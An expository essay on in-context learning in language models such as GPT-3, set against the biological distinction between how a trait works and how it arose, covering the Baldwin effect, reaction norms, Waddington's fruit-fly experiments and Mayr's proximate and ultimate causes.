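# In-context learning and the distinction between how a neural network works and how it came to be

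## Two questions about a trained network

In-context learning is the improvement at a task that a trained neural network gets from examples or instructions in its input, without any change to the network itself. It lets a person give a chatbot two or three samples of what they want and get more of the same kind. It became widely known in 2020, when OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model (a network that predicts how a text continues) much larger than earlier ones. People who study machines or animals usually separate the question of how a thing works from the question of how it came to be that way. In-context learning complicates this separation because the network acquires some of its behavior while it runs.

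Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested GPT-3 on made-up words in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced the model. They gave it a definition of "whatpu", a small furry animal, and a sentence that used the word. They then defined "farduddle" as jumping up and down very fast, and GPT-3 wrote a sentence using it. It did the same for "yalubalu", a vegetable like a big pumpkin. When they defined a fourth word, "Burringo", as a car with very fast acceleration, the prompt already contained three invented words, each with a definition and an example sentence. GPT-3 continued with a sentence about "a Burringo that my father drives to work every day".

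The test was informal. Brown and colleagues tried six words in one sitting and didn't score the results, though they kept every attempt. Still, the sentence is correct, which raises two questions. How did GPT-3 produce it, and how did it gain the ability to do so?

### Weights, tokens and context

A neural network is a long calculation that turns one list of numbers into another. Training sets some of the numbers in this calculation, called weights, and ordinary use doesn't change them. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token becomes a list of numbers. One run from input to output is called a forward pass, and the intermediate numbers it produces are called activations. In a language model, the output is a probability for every token that might come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again, so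 generating a sentence of fifteen words takes at least fifteen forward passes. The text available to the network on each pass is its context, which in GPT-3 can be up to 2,048 tokens long.

GPT-3 is a transformer, a design from 2017 whose main component is attention. Each of its 96 layers contains 96 attention heads. At every position in the text, a head computes a query, a key and a value, each a short list of numbers. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that and earlier positions, then combines the values from those positions in proportion to how well their keys match the query. This is how information from "car" in the definition can reach the position where GPT-3 is generating the sentence about the Burringo. The weights determine what counts as a match between positions in the context.

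The weights start out random. Training adjusts them by gradient descent: a program runs the network on a passage, checks how much probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and works out for each weight whether a small increase would raise or lower that probability. It then moves every weight a little in the helpful direction. For a token x that follows a context c, one step is

w′ = w + η ∇ log p(x | c; w)

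where w stands for all the weights, η for the size of the step and ∇ for the list of slopes, one per weight. (The "descent" is in the prediction error, which is the negative of the quantity that rises here.) GPT-3 went through 300 billion tokens in training. At its full batch of 3.2 million tokens per update, that comes to roughly 94,000 updates. After that the weights stayed put, and none of them changed during the Burringo test.

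A trained network can thus draw on information in its weights or in its context. In-weights learning stores information by changing the weights during training, while in-context learning uses information in the context without changing the weights. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) measured each separately. They trained small transformers on sequences of handwritten characters, each followed by a fixed number as its label. To test in-weights learning, they presented a familiar character that appeared nowhere else in the context, so that only the weights could supply the label. To test in-context learning, they took two characters that were not in the training data, assigned them labels at random, and put four labelled examples of each in the context.

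Language rarely separates the two so cleanly. GPT-3 got the meaning of "Burringo" from the context and its knowledge of garages and fathers from the weights. The sixth word, "screeg", meant to swing a sword at something, and GPT-3 wrote "screeghed", taking the stem from the context and the past tense from its training on English. A model's use of an invented word therefore doesn't prove in-context learning. In *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-J made-up adjectives such as "pepulative", which appear nowhere in its training text. They compared the nouns it formed from these adjectives with the predictions of rule-based and analogical models of human speakers. GPT-J could choose an ending without any definition of the adjective, by analogy with words it had stored.

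A better sign of in-context learning is a score that rises with the number of examples. On LAMBADA, a test in which the model supplies the last word of a passage, GPT-3 got 72.5% right with one worked example in the context and 86.4% with several, using the same weights both times.

### Explaining by parts and explaining by history

Philosophers of science have names for the two questions about the Burringo sentence. A constitutive explanation explains what a system does by its parts and how they are organised now. An etiological explanation explains a system or trait by the history that produced it. Wesley Salmon drew the distinction in 1984, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* illustrates it with an expanding balloon. The etiological explanation is that someone heated the balloon, and the constitutive explanation is that the molecules inside now move faster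 and strike the skin harder. Biologists use a related pair of terms, proximate and ultimate causes, from a 1961 paper by Ernst Mayr.

An etiological explanation can succeed by naming a single cause that made a difference, such as smoking for lung cancer, without describing the steps in between. A constitutive explanation has to reveal something about how the system works inside. "GPT-3 used the word by in-context learning" doesn't do this, since it only renames the behaviour. The search for constitutive explanations of neural networks is now a field of its own, called mechanistic interpretability. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) defines the field's aim in these same terms of parts, activities and organisation.

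A constitutive explanation of the Burringo sentence might start with attention heads that register whether each token in an entry belongs to the new word, its meaning, or the sample sentence. Later heads would use the finished entries to determine which of these roles comes next. Heads after those would retrieve whatever fills that role in the current entry, so that the model outputs "Burringo" rather than "whatpu". This is an extrapolation from evidence about other models on simpler tasks, because OpenAI did not release GPT-3's weights.

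The closest match is *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025), a study of Meta's open model Llama3-70B. The researchers gave the model triples of random tokens that followed the pattern ABA or ABB. After two complete triples, it finished a third correctly 95% of the time. To find out which heads were responsible, the researchers copied activations from a run on one pattern into a run on the other and checked whether the answer switched. They found three groups of heads. Those in early layers turn tokens into something like the variables A and B, those in middle layers predict the next variable, and those in late layers retrieve the token that the variable stands for. The middle group hardly overlaps with induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Disabling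 the top-ranked heads in any group quickly drove the probability of the right answer towards zero, whereas the researchers could disable nearly all of the least relevant heads in the same layers before that happened. The heads' outputs kept some trace of the particular tokens, so the variables were not perfectly abstract. A rule with two variables is also much simpler than a sentence about a car.

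Models that get such a task right can do so in different ways. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, built a test that reveals the difference. A prompt assigns endings to four meanings, say "-il" for small, "-or" for big, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. It shows three of the four combinations on invented words, including "zud-or-um" for one big zud, and asks for the fourth, many big wugs. A model that applies the definitions should answer "wug-or-nak", while one that copies the nearest example should answer "wug-or-um". Of 17 models, eight clearly favoured the correct form, six clearly favoured the copy, and three fell between. Size alone did not determine the result, since the 12-billion-weight Pythia model copied while a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights applied the definitions. When the researchers blocked attention to the word "many", the largest Qwen3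 model in the test switched to the copied answer. Blocking attention to the ending "-um" switched a Pythia model from the copied answer to the correct one.

GPT-3's own answers contain a hint of both. Its yalubalu sentence is about a trip to Africa, which the vegetable's definition doesn't mention but the human-written whatpu sentence does. The Burringo sentence isn't obviously based on an earlier example.

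An etiological explanation of the same ability starts from the training text. Ordinary prose often repeats a template with new contents, and dictionary entries are the clearest example. Weights that use the first instance to predict the second make better predictions, so gradient descent favours them. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*. They looked for pairs of phrases in a passage such that one gradient step on the earlier phrase made the later one easier to predict. They replaced the last token of each later phrase with a random one, then continued training several GPT-2 models, predecessors of GPT-3, on the altered text. Accuracy on in-context tasks fell by 51% relative to models trained on clean text. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen tokens reduced accuracy by 2%. This is good evidence that parallel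 phrases make a difference to in-context learning, as smoking does to cancer. It is weaker evidence about how the ability first arose, because the models could already learn in context before the experiment began, and the noise may have made them unlearn it.

The test with the endings shows the ability forming during training. OLMo-2-7B is an open model with saved copies from many points in its training. Between 336 and 630 billion tokens, the meaning asked for overtook the nearest example as the main influence on its answer. The model began to pick the right form from four options more often than chance only at about 1.5 trillion tokens, and it needed about 3.6 trillion to write that form unaided on even 15% of prompts. The kind of text also mattered. Yang, Guo and colleagues continued training a smaller model with 3% of its text replaced by documents that define endings and then use them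 to answer queries. Its rate of correct answers rose from near zero to near the maximum. Passages that only contained definitions did not have this effect.

### Three processes

In-context learning depends on the network's design as well as its training text. Chan and colleagues also trained recurrent networks, an older design that takes in a sequence one step at a time, on the same characters as their transformers and with the same number of weights. The recurrent networks did not acquire in-context learning. People chose the design before any weight had a value, so a full account of the Burringo sentence involves three processes that run at very different speeds.

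| Process | What changes | Rough duration | How long the result lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | The architecture, the training text and the training method | Years | Until people choose differently |
| Training | The weights | Weeks to months | Until someone trains the network again |
| Adaptation in context | The activations | Under a second to hours | Until the context ends |

People design networks by keeping what performs well and dropping what does not. Chan and colleagues point out that nobody designed the transformer, or the objective of predicting the next token, with in-context learning in mind. The same is not quite true of GPT-3. Brown and colleagues suspected that larger models would be better at learning in context, and they built a model with 175 billion weights to find out.

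Training is automatic once the design is fixed, and it uses far more text than any prompt can hold. GPT-3 trained on about 146 million times as many tokens as fit in its context. Of the three, only adaptation in context happens while the model is in use. It depends on the other two, since a transformer with random weights gains nothing from three worked examples.

### Where the three examples belong

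Part of a good explanation of why GPT-3 answered the definition of "Burringo" with that kind of sentence is that it had already processed "whatpu", "farduddle" and "yalubalu". This is a learning history, because those earlier events changed how the model handled a later one. In Salmon's division, it belongs to the etiology.

But the three examples are part of the input to the same forward passes that produce the sentence, and attention heads draw on them at every step. The model learns whatever it learns from them during the operation that a constitutive explanation describes, so any such explanation has to include them too.

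One response is to deny that in-context learning is learning. A pocket calculator that has received "3" and "+" treats the next key differently, but nobody would say it has learned from the earlier keys. Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025), in *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks*, note that in-context learning can also be seen as a form of inference, carried out in the activations as information flows from input to output. On that view, the three examples are just input, and the network's learning history ended with training. But a calculator doesn't get better at addition by doing sums, whereas GPT-3 gets better at a task as it is given more examples. Brown and colleagues plot its accuracy against the number of examples, much as one would plot a student's progress.

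"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" leaves open how much of this was new learning. GPT-3 might learn a task from scratch when it is given the examples, or it might recognise one it had already learned in training. The paper suggests that the answer varies by task. Translation must be learned in training, while the use of nonsense words seems especially likely to be learned from the prompt. If that is right about nonsense words, the Burringo sentence depends on learning that happened while the network was running.

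Instead of putting the three entries in the context, someone could have trained the model on them for a few more steps of gradient descent. The entries would then indisputably have been part of the model's past, and the model might still have written the same sentence about the Burringo.

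## Plasticity and the Baldwin effect, 1896–1953

A language model may use "Burringo" correctly because the definition is in its context, or because someone trained it on the definition. Biologists face a similar choice of explanations for animal behavior. A chick may refuse a bad-tasting caterpillar because it pecked one earlier, or because it hatched with an aversion to that kind. In the nineteenth century, biologists also wanted to know whether a learned habit in ancestors could become an instinct in their descendants.

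Charles Darwin thought that habits sometimes became hereditary directly. This idea is named after Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, and by the 1890s the German zoologist August Weismann had cast doubt on it with experiments and theory. Yet some instincts still looked very much like old habits. In 1896 three people independently proposed how natural selection could produce this resemblance: the American psychologist James Mark Baldwin, the English comparative psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan and the American palaeontologist Henry Fairfield Osborn. Radick's *The Baldwin Effect and the Potentialities for Thoughtful Darwinism around 1900* recounts that Morgan presented the idea at a meeting of the New York Academy of Science and found Baldwin presenting it too. Baldwin called it organic selection, but biologists now call it the Baldwin effect.

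### Learning first, instinct later

In *A New Factor in Evolution* (1896), Baldwin imagines animals that hold things with the thumb and fingers on the same side. Under pressure, some work out how to grip with the thumb opposite the fingers, and the new grip is so useful that young animals without it die. Those born with enough intelligence or dexterity to learn it survive and pass on that capacity, but each of their offspring still has to learn the grip.

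The animals still differ slightly from birth, and occasionally one has nerve connections that already do part of the work, so it learns the grip sooner. Now that the species uses the grip, this variation, which would have been worth little before, helps the animal leave more offspring. The average animal of the next generation needs slightly less practice, and new variations arise around this new average. After enough generations, the animals may grip this way without practice. In *Organic Selection* (1897), Baldwin adopted Morgan's term "coincident variations" for inborn differences that happen to match what individuals acquire, and described the acquired changes as their "fostering nurses". Morgan summarized the process as "Modification would lead; variation follow in its wake." He thought it mattered most when conditions changed too fast for inherited variations to keep up.

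In the Baldwin effect, nothing an animal learns enters its eggs or sperm. Suppose that one of two identical twins practises the grip and the other never gets the chance. On Lamarck's theory, the first twin's offspring should start with an advantage, even if they never see their parent use the grip. On Baldwin's, both sets of offspring inherit the same capacity, and practice matters only because the twin without the grip may die before it has any offspring. Turney explains the difference in terms of mappings in *Myths and Legends of the Baldwin Effect*. Development maps a genotype (an organism's hereditary make-up) and an environment to a body and its behaviour. The Baldwin effect needs only this mapping and differences in survival. Lamarckian inheritance also needs a reverse mapping, from the altered body back to a matching genotype, so an animal that stretched its neck to reach leaves would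 have to rewrite its own genes for neck length.

However, learning that keeps the animals alive also hides their inborn differences from selection, since an animal that quickly learns the grip eats as well as one born with it. Baldwin accepted that the species might therefore go without the instinct "indefinitely", but argued that an instinct can still be useful in ways that learning isn't. Turney lists several drawbacks of learning: an animal is vulnerable until it has finished learning, trial and error with snakes is dangerous, and some individuals never get the right experience. So the effect requires learning that is good enough to save the population but slow, risky or unreliable enough that an instinct is an advantage. Where learning is quick and has few drawbacks, a species may go on learning the same thing forever.

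The psychologist James McKeen Cattell raised another objection in his *Review of "A New Factor in Evolution" by James Mark Baldwin*. If the capacity to adapt is itself an inborn variation, he argued, then chance variation and natural selection already explain everything, and Baldwin had found no new factor. Cattell was right about the mechanism, but Baldwin's contribution concerns the direction of selection, because which inborn variations are useful depends on what the animals have already learned to do. A full history of an instinct may therefore have to include what earlier animals learned, even though their offspring did not inherit that learning.

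It is unclear how often this has happened. In *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution* (2014), Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari saw no clear empirical evidence for Baldwin effects, despite the excitement that a 1987 computer simulation had created.

### The reaction norm

Learning is one kind of plasticity, the capacity of one genotype to produce different traits in different environments. Tanning and growing calluses are others. In 1909, the German zoologist Richard Woltereck showed how to graph plasticity, using the water flea *Daphnia*. *Daphnia* can reproduce asexually, so Woltereck could raise lines of animals with the same genotype. According to Peirson, in *Richard Woltereck's Concept of Reaktionsnorm*, he gave them different amounts of food and plotted the relative height of their heads against the food level. Each line had its own curve. Woltereck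 called the full range of a genotype's possible responses its *Reaktionsnorm*, or reaction norm. Biologists now often use the term for a single curve.

The best-known curve in *Daphnia* describes its response to predators rather than food. When the animals detect chemicals that predators release into the water, they grow a protective helmet and a tail spine. Without the chemicals, animals with the same genotype grow the ordinary shape. *An Evolutionary Perspective on Modes of Learning in Transformers* (Ku, Griffiths and Chan, 2025) uses this as its example of plasticity, and compares the genotype to a network's fixed weights and the chemicals to the network's context.

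A short formula covers both cases:

trait = g(genotype, environment)

The function g stands for development. Fixing the genotype G leaves a function of the environment alone, g(G, ·), called the reaction norm. Each animal grows up once, so it reveals only one point on this curve. A biologist needs more animals with the same genotype to plot the rest.

"The trait this genotype produces" is therefore an incomplete description unless it specifies an environment. The genotype in the example produces a helmet in water with predators and no helmet in water without them. Comparing two genetic lines can also require specifying an environment. If their curves cross, one line has the taller head when food is scarce and the other when it is plentiful, so neither has the taller head in every environment. Wilhelm Johannsen, the botanist whose experiments with genetically uniform lines Woltereck had copied,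 even equated the genotype with the reaction norm.

The English zoologist Raphael Weldon had already made a similar point about *Daphnia* in 1902. His student Ernest Warren found that their spines grew shorter as the water became more polluted, but offspring born in pure water grew full-length spines. Weldon told an audience in Belfast that the spine's condition was neither exclusively acquired nor exclusively inherited.

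In this formula, practice and experience are part of the environment. An animal that learns the thumb grip keeps the same genotype and reaction norm, but selection can replace that genotype with others over generations. At the start of the Baldwin effect, the grip appears only in environments where the animal has a need and a chance to practise it, and by the end it appears in nearly all the environments the species meets. The reaction norm is steep when the grip is called "acquired" and flat when it is called "inherited", though even a flat reaction norm depends on an environment, because no animal develops without one.

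### Waddington's flies

Conrad Waddington, a geneticist in Edinburgh, turned a steep curve into a much flatter one in the laboratory. *Genetic Assimilation of an Acquired Character* (Waddington, 1953) reports that he began with a wild strain of fruit flies whose wings all had a complete posterior crossvein, a short vein that connects two longer ones. He kept pupae at 40 °C for four hours. Of the 2,213 flies that emerged, 747 (33.8%) had a gap in the crossvein or lacked it. He called these flies crossveinless.

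Waddington started two lines from this stock and gave both the heat shock in every generation. He bred one line only from crossveinless flies and the other only from flies with normal wings. The percentages below are for flies that had received the shock.

| Generation | Bred from crossveinless flies | Bred from normal flies |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36.0% | 18.4% |
| 5 | 62.2% | 34.1% |
| 16 | 84.9% | 6.7% |
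| 23 | 96.7% | 13.6% |

Part of the jump at generation 5 came from a change in method rather than from evolution. Waddington had just found that the shock worked best on pupae 21 to 23 hours old and stopped using younger ones, so the figure rose in both lines. He had no good explanation for the later rise in the line bred from normal flies, but the gap between the lines is still very large.

He also raised some flies from the crossveinless line without any shock. None of these lacked the vein until generation 14, when a few did. By generation 16 the proportion was 1–2%. From these flies he bred four "high" lines, in which between 67% and 95% were crossveinless at an ordinary 25 °C. At 18 °C the figure was 99% or 100%, even though the trait had first appeared in response to heat. Waddington called this process genetic assimilation, in which selection causes a trait first produced by an environmental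 cue to appear without that cue. An unshocked fly from a high line and a shocked fly from the original stock could have the same gap in the same vein, and an observer could not tell from the wing how the gap had come about.

It might seem that heat had written the trait into the flies' heredity, but the other lines make this unlikely. The line bred from normal flies had received as many shocks, and its unshocked members were never crossveinless. Waddington also bred four "low" lines out of the crossveinless line. Their ancestors had acquired the trait for generation after generation, just like those of the high lines. Yet in three of the four, fewer than 2% of flies showed it at 25 °C without a shock. (The fourth had 19%.)

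Selection on existing differences can explain the result. *Evolution of genetic assimilation* illustrates how with a model in which a fly becomes crossveinless if its level of some activating substance, x, exceeds a threshold θ that depends on the environment:

crossveinless if x > θ(environment)

A heat shock lowers the threshold. In the original stock, some flies exceed the lowered threshold but practically none exceed the normal one. The shock therefore shows which flies have a high x, and breeding from them raises the average x. Eventually some flies exceed even the normal threshold and need no shock.

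Waddington's percentages allow a rough check. Suppose that x follows a bell curve with a constant standard deviation, the usual measure of the curve's width. In generation 16, 84.9% of shocked flies and about 1.5% of unshocked ones were over their thresholds, which puts the threshold for shocked flies 3.2 standard deviations below the threshold for unshocked ones. In the original stock, 33.8% exceeded the lower threshold, so only about one fly in 7,000 would have exceeded the higher one. That agrees with Waddington's failure to find any, although the estimate is crude because the timing of the shock changed.

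Waddington's crosses showed that many genes contributed, including some on the X chromosome. He thought that the original stock already contained the variants, since selection began to work at once, and saw no reason to suppose that new mutations had arisen. The genetics blog Genes to Genomes reports that Fanti, Piacentini and colleagues later repeated the procedure with modern sequencing and found that selection can also produce assimilation from new mutations.

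The palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson named the Baldwin effect in an essay printed immediately before Waddington's paper in the same issue of *Evolution*. The two processes are easy to confuse because both can end with individuals inheriting a trait that their ancestors had to acquire. In the Baldwin effect, the acquired trait keeps individuals alive, which gives the population time to evolve a hereditary version. The broken vein had no known benefit to Waddington's flies. He chose it arbitrarily from several abnormalities that the heat produced, and he decided which flies would breed. The heat exposed hereditary differences that had been invisible, whereas learning, in Baldwin's account, tends to hide them.

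The Baldwin effect also includes more than the final replacement of learning by instinct. Santos and colleagues divide it into two transitions: plasticity first becomes beneficial, and the learned trait then evolves genetically. They warn against equating the Baldwin effect with genetic assimilation. A species could evolve to learn the thumb grip faster and never acquire the instinct. Waddington's experiment is strong evidence that selection can make an acquired trait hereditary, but it doesn't test whether plasticity rescues populations in the wild.

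### When selection favours plasticity

Ku and colleagues summarise the conditions that biologists have worked out, drawing on a 1989 paper by Stephen Stearns and a 1998 one by Thomas DeWitt and colleagues. Selection favours plasticity when the environment varies, when a reliable cue indicates its present state, and when the costs of being plastic are low. A simplified case shows how these interact. Suppose there are two environments, each with its own best trait, and that having the right one is worth b. The commoner environment occurs with frequency p. A plastic organism reads a cue, develops the right trait with probability q in either environment, and pays a cost c for its flexibility. It gets bq − c on average, while an organism that always has the trait for the commoner environment gets bp. Plasticity wins if

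q − p > c/b

With p at 0.6 and q at 0.9, plasticity is worth having as long as its penalty is less than 30% of the benefit. With p at 0.95, the fixed trait does better even if plasticity carries no penalty, because the cue is wrong 10% of the time and a constant guess is wrong only 5% of the time.

This matters because biologists have rarely detected costs of plasticity despite a determined search, as Scheiner and Holt note. DeWitt and colleagues distinguished these costs, where an organism does worse by producing a trait plastically than by having it fixed, from limits, where a plastic organism cannot produce the best trait at all. Imperfect information is a better-supported obstacle. Langerhans and DeWitt (2002) found that snails defend themselves even against sunfish that don't eat snails, which leaves them worse off for no benefit. The inequality is too simple for this case because it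 treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, while a snail that ignores a real predator loses more than one that defends itself needlessly.

The same conditions affect whether evolution replaces learning with instinct or the reverse. In 1899 the English anatomist Ray Lankester argued that over the long run instincts give way to what he called "educability". His evidence was that extinct mammals had much smaller brains than living mammals of similar size, which bears only indirectly on learning. Baldwin thought that humans had lost instincts to make room for what they learn from one another. In the inequality, a more stable environment raises p and favours the fixed trait, while a less stable one lowers p and favours learning, provided the cues remain good.

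## Mayr's proximate and ultimate causes, from 1961

A shocked fly from Waddington's crossveinless line had a broken vein partly because of four hours of heat and partly because of many generations of selective breeding. Biologists would call the heat a proximate cause and the breeding an ultimate one. Ernst Mayr, a Harvard zoologist and one of the founders of the modern theory of evolution, popularized these terms, which he explained in *Science* in November 1961. Laland, Sterelny and colleagues (2011) point out in *Cause and Effect in Biology Revisited* that other biologists had drawn the distinction before him, at least as early as 1938. The word "ultimate" is older still, and Mayr (1993) thought it came from natural theology, where it meant "caused by God". By then he usually wrote "evolutionary" instead.

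### Why a warbler left New Hampshire

Mayr asked why a warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire had begun migrating south on the night of 25 August. He gave four causes and considered them equally legitimate.

| Mayr's name for the cause | Why the warbler left | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Ecological | It eats insects and would starve in a New Hampshire winter | Ultimate |
| Genetic | Its species has evolved a genetic constitution that makes it respond to the right signals | Ultimate |
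| Intrinsic physiological | The days had become short enough for its body to be ready | Proximate |
| Extrinsic physiological | A cold air mass with northerly winds arrived that day | Proximate |

The proximate causes are the state of the bird and the conditions it responded to. The ultimate causes explain why warblers respond to those conditions by migrating, while a screech owl nesting nearby stays for the winter. Starvation is an ultimate cause even though the warbler left while there was still plenty to eat, because in earlier winters birds that stayed died and those that left went on to have descendants. Mayr wrote that ultimate causes have a history, and that natural selection built them into the system over "many thousands of generations".

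Mayr wanted to end a kind of argument in which both sides are right. His example came from the physiologist Jacques Loeb. Earlier writers had explained the growth of a tadpole's legs as an adaptation to life on land. Loeb objected that even the youngest tadpole, which can't live on land, will grow legs if fed thyroid gland. The two explanations are compatible, because the thyroid explains how the legs grow and adaptation explains why frogs have a thyroid that works this way.

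An ornithologist who knew the warbler's physiology and the weather could predict its departure without knowing anything about its ancestors. Philosophers say that the present state "screens off" the history. Mayr wouldn't have thought this made the history useless, because he denied that an explanation has to predict anything. He thought natural selection explains a great deal even though it predicts very little. He wrote that nobody looking at the reptiles of the Permian period would have guessed that one of the most undistinguished branches would give rise to the mammals.

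### Open and closed programs

Mayr also stated the distinction in computing terms. Functional biologists, such as physiologists, study how an organism decodes the program in its DNA. Evolutionary biologists study the history of these programs and the laws that govern how they change between generations. Mayr took the comparison with computers quite literally, and called the DNA code of a fertilised egg the program for an individual's "behavior computer".

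Mayr recognised that a program that fixed every response would leave an animal nothing to learn, and wrote that the programming is "only in part rigid". Some codes specify a behaviour exactly, while others specify only a general capacity or a reaction norm, the kind of curve that Woltereck plotted for *Daphnia*.

Mayr illustrated this with two birds. Cowbirds grow up in the nests of other species, such as song sparrows. As soon as a young cowbird is independent, it seeks the company of other young cowbirds, even though it has never seen one. Its program contains some sort of image of its own kind. A newly hatched goose will accept the first moving object it can follow as its parent, because its program contains only the capacity to acquire such an image.

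Biologists call the gosling's kind of learning imprinting. *Back to basics*, a paper about imprinting's influence on the psychologist John Bowlby, describes the observations of Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen, who developed the idea. Goslings followed in much the same way every time without being taught, but what they followed could vary. In *The Return of the Whole Organism*, Bateson calls imprinting tightly constrained learning at a particular stage of the life cycle.

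Mayr later called programs like the cowbird's "closed" and those like the gosling's "open". He was using the term "closed program" by 1964, and discussed both kinds in an article for *American Scientist* in 1974. In *The Idea of Teleology*, Mayr (1992) defines a closed program as one whose complete instructions are in the DNA, and an open program as one that can take in further information during life. He thought most insect instincts were closed and most behaviour of higher animals was open, though even a solitary wasp learns the site of its nest from experience. *Linking appraisal to behavioral flexibility in animals*, which adopts Mayr's terms, says that selection produces closed programs where one response to a stimulus is reliably right. This fits the rule that a fixed trait does better than a plastic one when the environment is stable enough.

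So Mayr included learning from the start, as part of the decoding. An animal's program determines what it can learn, at what age, and how long it will remember it. The program, whether open or closed, has an evolutionary history. Mayr wrote that even the range of possible variation is part of what the code specifies.

Natural selection explains an animal's capacity to learn better than it explains what the animal has learned. Suppose a gosling hatches in front of a farmer and follows the farmer's boots. Natural selection explains why the gosling follows something and why it settled on something so soon after hatching, but not why it settled on the boots, which depends on what moved past it first.

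Mayr noted that "why?" can mean either "how come?" or "what for?", and said that evolutionary biologists have the historical "how come?" in mind. Yet "How come this gosling follows boots?" is also a question about history, and we can't answer it from the evolution of geese. Mayr reminded a critic in 1993 that ultimate causes are those that shape the genetic program, so by his definition the farmer's walk past the nest is a proximate cause, like the short days and the cold front.

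In *The Idea of Teleology*, Mayr observes that the DNA in a male turkey's cells does not directly control his display to a hen. During development, the genetic program lays down what Mayr called a somatic program in the turkey's nervous system, which then works independently. Mayr also thought that a program's origin was irrelevant to its definition, since its information could come from evolution or experience. An adult goose acts on information from both sources, but in Mayr's scheme only the information from evolution has ultimate causes.

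### Three claims in one example

Mayr's warbler example combines three claims that can look like one. One is that how something works and how it came to be are two different kinds of question, whose answers don't compete. The tadpole's legs illustrate this claim. The claim would hold even if Lamarck had been right about heredity, because people could still ask how a giraffe's neck works and, separately, how giraffes came to have such necks.

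Mayr's example also implies that the two kinds of cause act on different timescales. The cold front arrived in a day, while the response to it took thousands of generations to evolve. Rama (2024), in *Explanatory Domains and Reciprocal Causation*, describes Mayr's proximate causes as acting on organisms during their development, and his ultimate causes on populations over the history of a lineage. Natural selection can't change a population in less than a generation, so the difference in timescale is almost unavoidable there. But a behaviour can also have a history within one life, as the gosling's does, and that history can be very short.

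Finally, Mayr held that nothing an individual acquires during its life changes the code. He considered the inheritance of acquired characteristics "quite unthinkable" once one pictured it as information passing from the body to the DNA of the germ cells. Waddington's flies fit this claim, because selection among existing genes can explain why their descendants inherited the broken vein.

The comparison with a trained network is fairly direct if the weights stand for the genetic program and training stands for evolution. In-context learning is consistent with the claim about questions, since one can still ask both how GPT-3 wrote its sentence about the Burringo and how it became able to. It is also consistent with the rule that nothing flows back, because the weights stay the same, though this would not hold for a network that changes its weights in use. The separation of timescales is harder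 to maintain, because GPT-3 processed the earlier invented words in the same forward passes that produced the sentence, whereas even a gosling imprints first and then spends weeks following.

Mayr's treatment of open programs suggests a reply that is correct about GPT-3's capacity to learn in context but doesn't explain this particular sentence. The reply is that in-context learning is only decoding, and only the slow history of training matters, because training had already fixed how GPT-3 would respond to any context. A gosling's DNA likewise fixes how it will respond to whatever moves first, but it doesn't explain why the gosling follows the boots.

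### Tinbergen adds development

In 1963 Tinbergen divided the study of behaviour into four questions. Three came from the biologist Julian Huxley's list of major problems in biology: causation, survival value and evolution. Tinbergen added ontogeny, the development of the individual. The table applies the four questions to a gosling that follows its mother. The column with Mayr's terms shows whether biologists usually class each question as proximate or ultimate.

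| Tinbergen's question | Asked of the gosling | Mayr's term | Concerned with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causation | Which sights and sounds set off the following, and what happens in the brain? | Proximate | The present |
| Ontogeny | Which experiences after hatching determined what it follows? | Proximate | The past |
| Survival value | How does following help a gosling to survive? | Ultimate | The present |
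| Evolution | From what ancestral behaviour did following evolve? | Ultimate | The past |

Mayr's four causes of migration don't correspond one to one with Tinbergen's four questions. Winter starvation concerns survival value and the genetic constitution concerns evolution, but day length and the cold front both concern causation, and none of the four concerns development. This gap is easy to miss in the warbler example because the account seems complete. Laland and colleagues note that learning and social transmission probably play important roles in the migration of some birds. If a bird had learned its route by flying with its elders, Mayr would have needed a fifth cause to account for that learning.

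Development fits badly into any two-way division. It belongs with physiology if the division is between the individual and its species, but with evolution if the division is between the present and the past. For the same reason, Mayr's terms can't simply replace Salmon's "etiological" and "constitutive". The farmer's boots are a proximate cause of the goose's behaviour, but they aren't part of anything now in the goose, so they belong to an etiological explanation of that behaviour rather than a constitutive one.

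Separating development from the other questions doesn't settle how the answers are related. Laland and colleagues think the answers depend on one another, and that cultural change can be classified as either development or evolution, depending on one's perspective. Konner (2021), in *Nine Levels*, proposes a longer list of levels of explanation, but describes both his framework and Tinbergen's as collections of models and explanations, to the extent that they are theories at all.

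### Peacocks and peahens

Fifty years after Mayr's paper, Laland and colleagues asked whether his distinction was still useful. They accepted that how-questions and why-questions need different answers, but they rejected a conclusion Mayr had drawn from this in later writings, that biologists can explain evolution without understanding development.

They argue that migration was a convenient example because causation seems to run in one direction. New Hampshire winters select for warblers that leave, and their leaving has no effect on the seasons. A biologist explaining migration can therefore take the seasons as given.

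The peacock's tail, by contrast, evolved because peahens preferred to mate with males that had certain tails, so an ultimate explanation of the tail has to include the peahens' preferences. But a peahen's choice of mate is a proximate matter, which depends on her inherited tendencies and her experience while growing up. The preferences also evolve, because differences between males' tails correlate with differences in fitness. Each trait is thus part of the environment that selects the other. Laland and colleagues call this reciprocal causation, and infer that a change in what peahens learn to prefer could start an evolutionary change in the tail.

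They make the same point with causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. In their diagram of Mayr's view, an animal's traits affect the next generation only through fitness, the number of offspring it leaves. On this view, anyone studying evolution can go straight from genes to fitness and skip the development in between. Their own diagram has more arrows, including some from an animal's traits to the environment in which later generations develop and undergo selection. Earthworms, for instance, alter the soil and so change the selection on their descendants, a process biologists call niche construction.

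Development can also affect which variants are available for selection. Cichlid fish in different African lakes have evolved very similar forms, which biologists often present as proof of the power of natural selection. Laland and colleagues suggest that the fish may be similar partly because they inherited the same system of development, which produces some shapes more readily than others.

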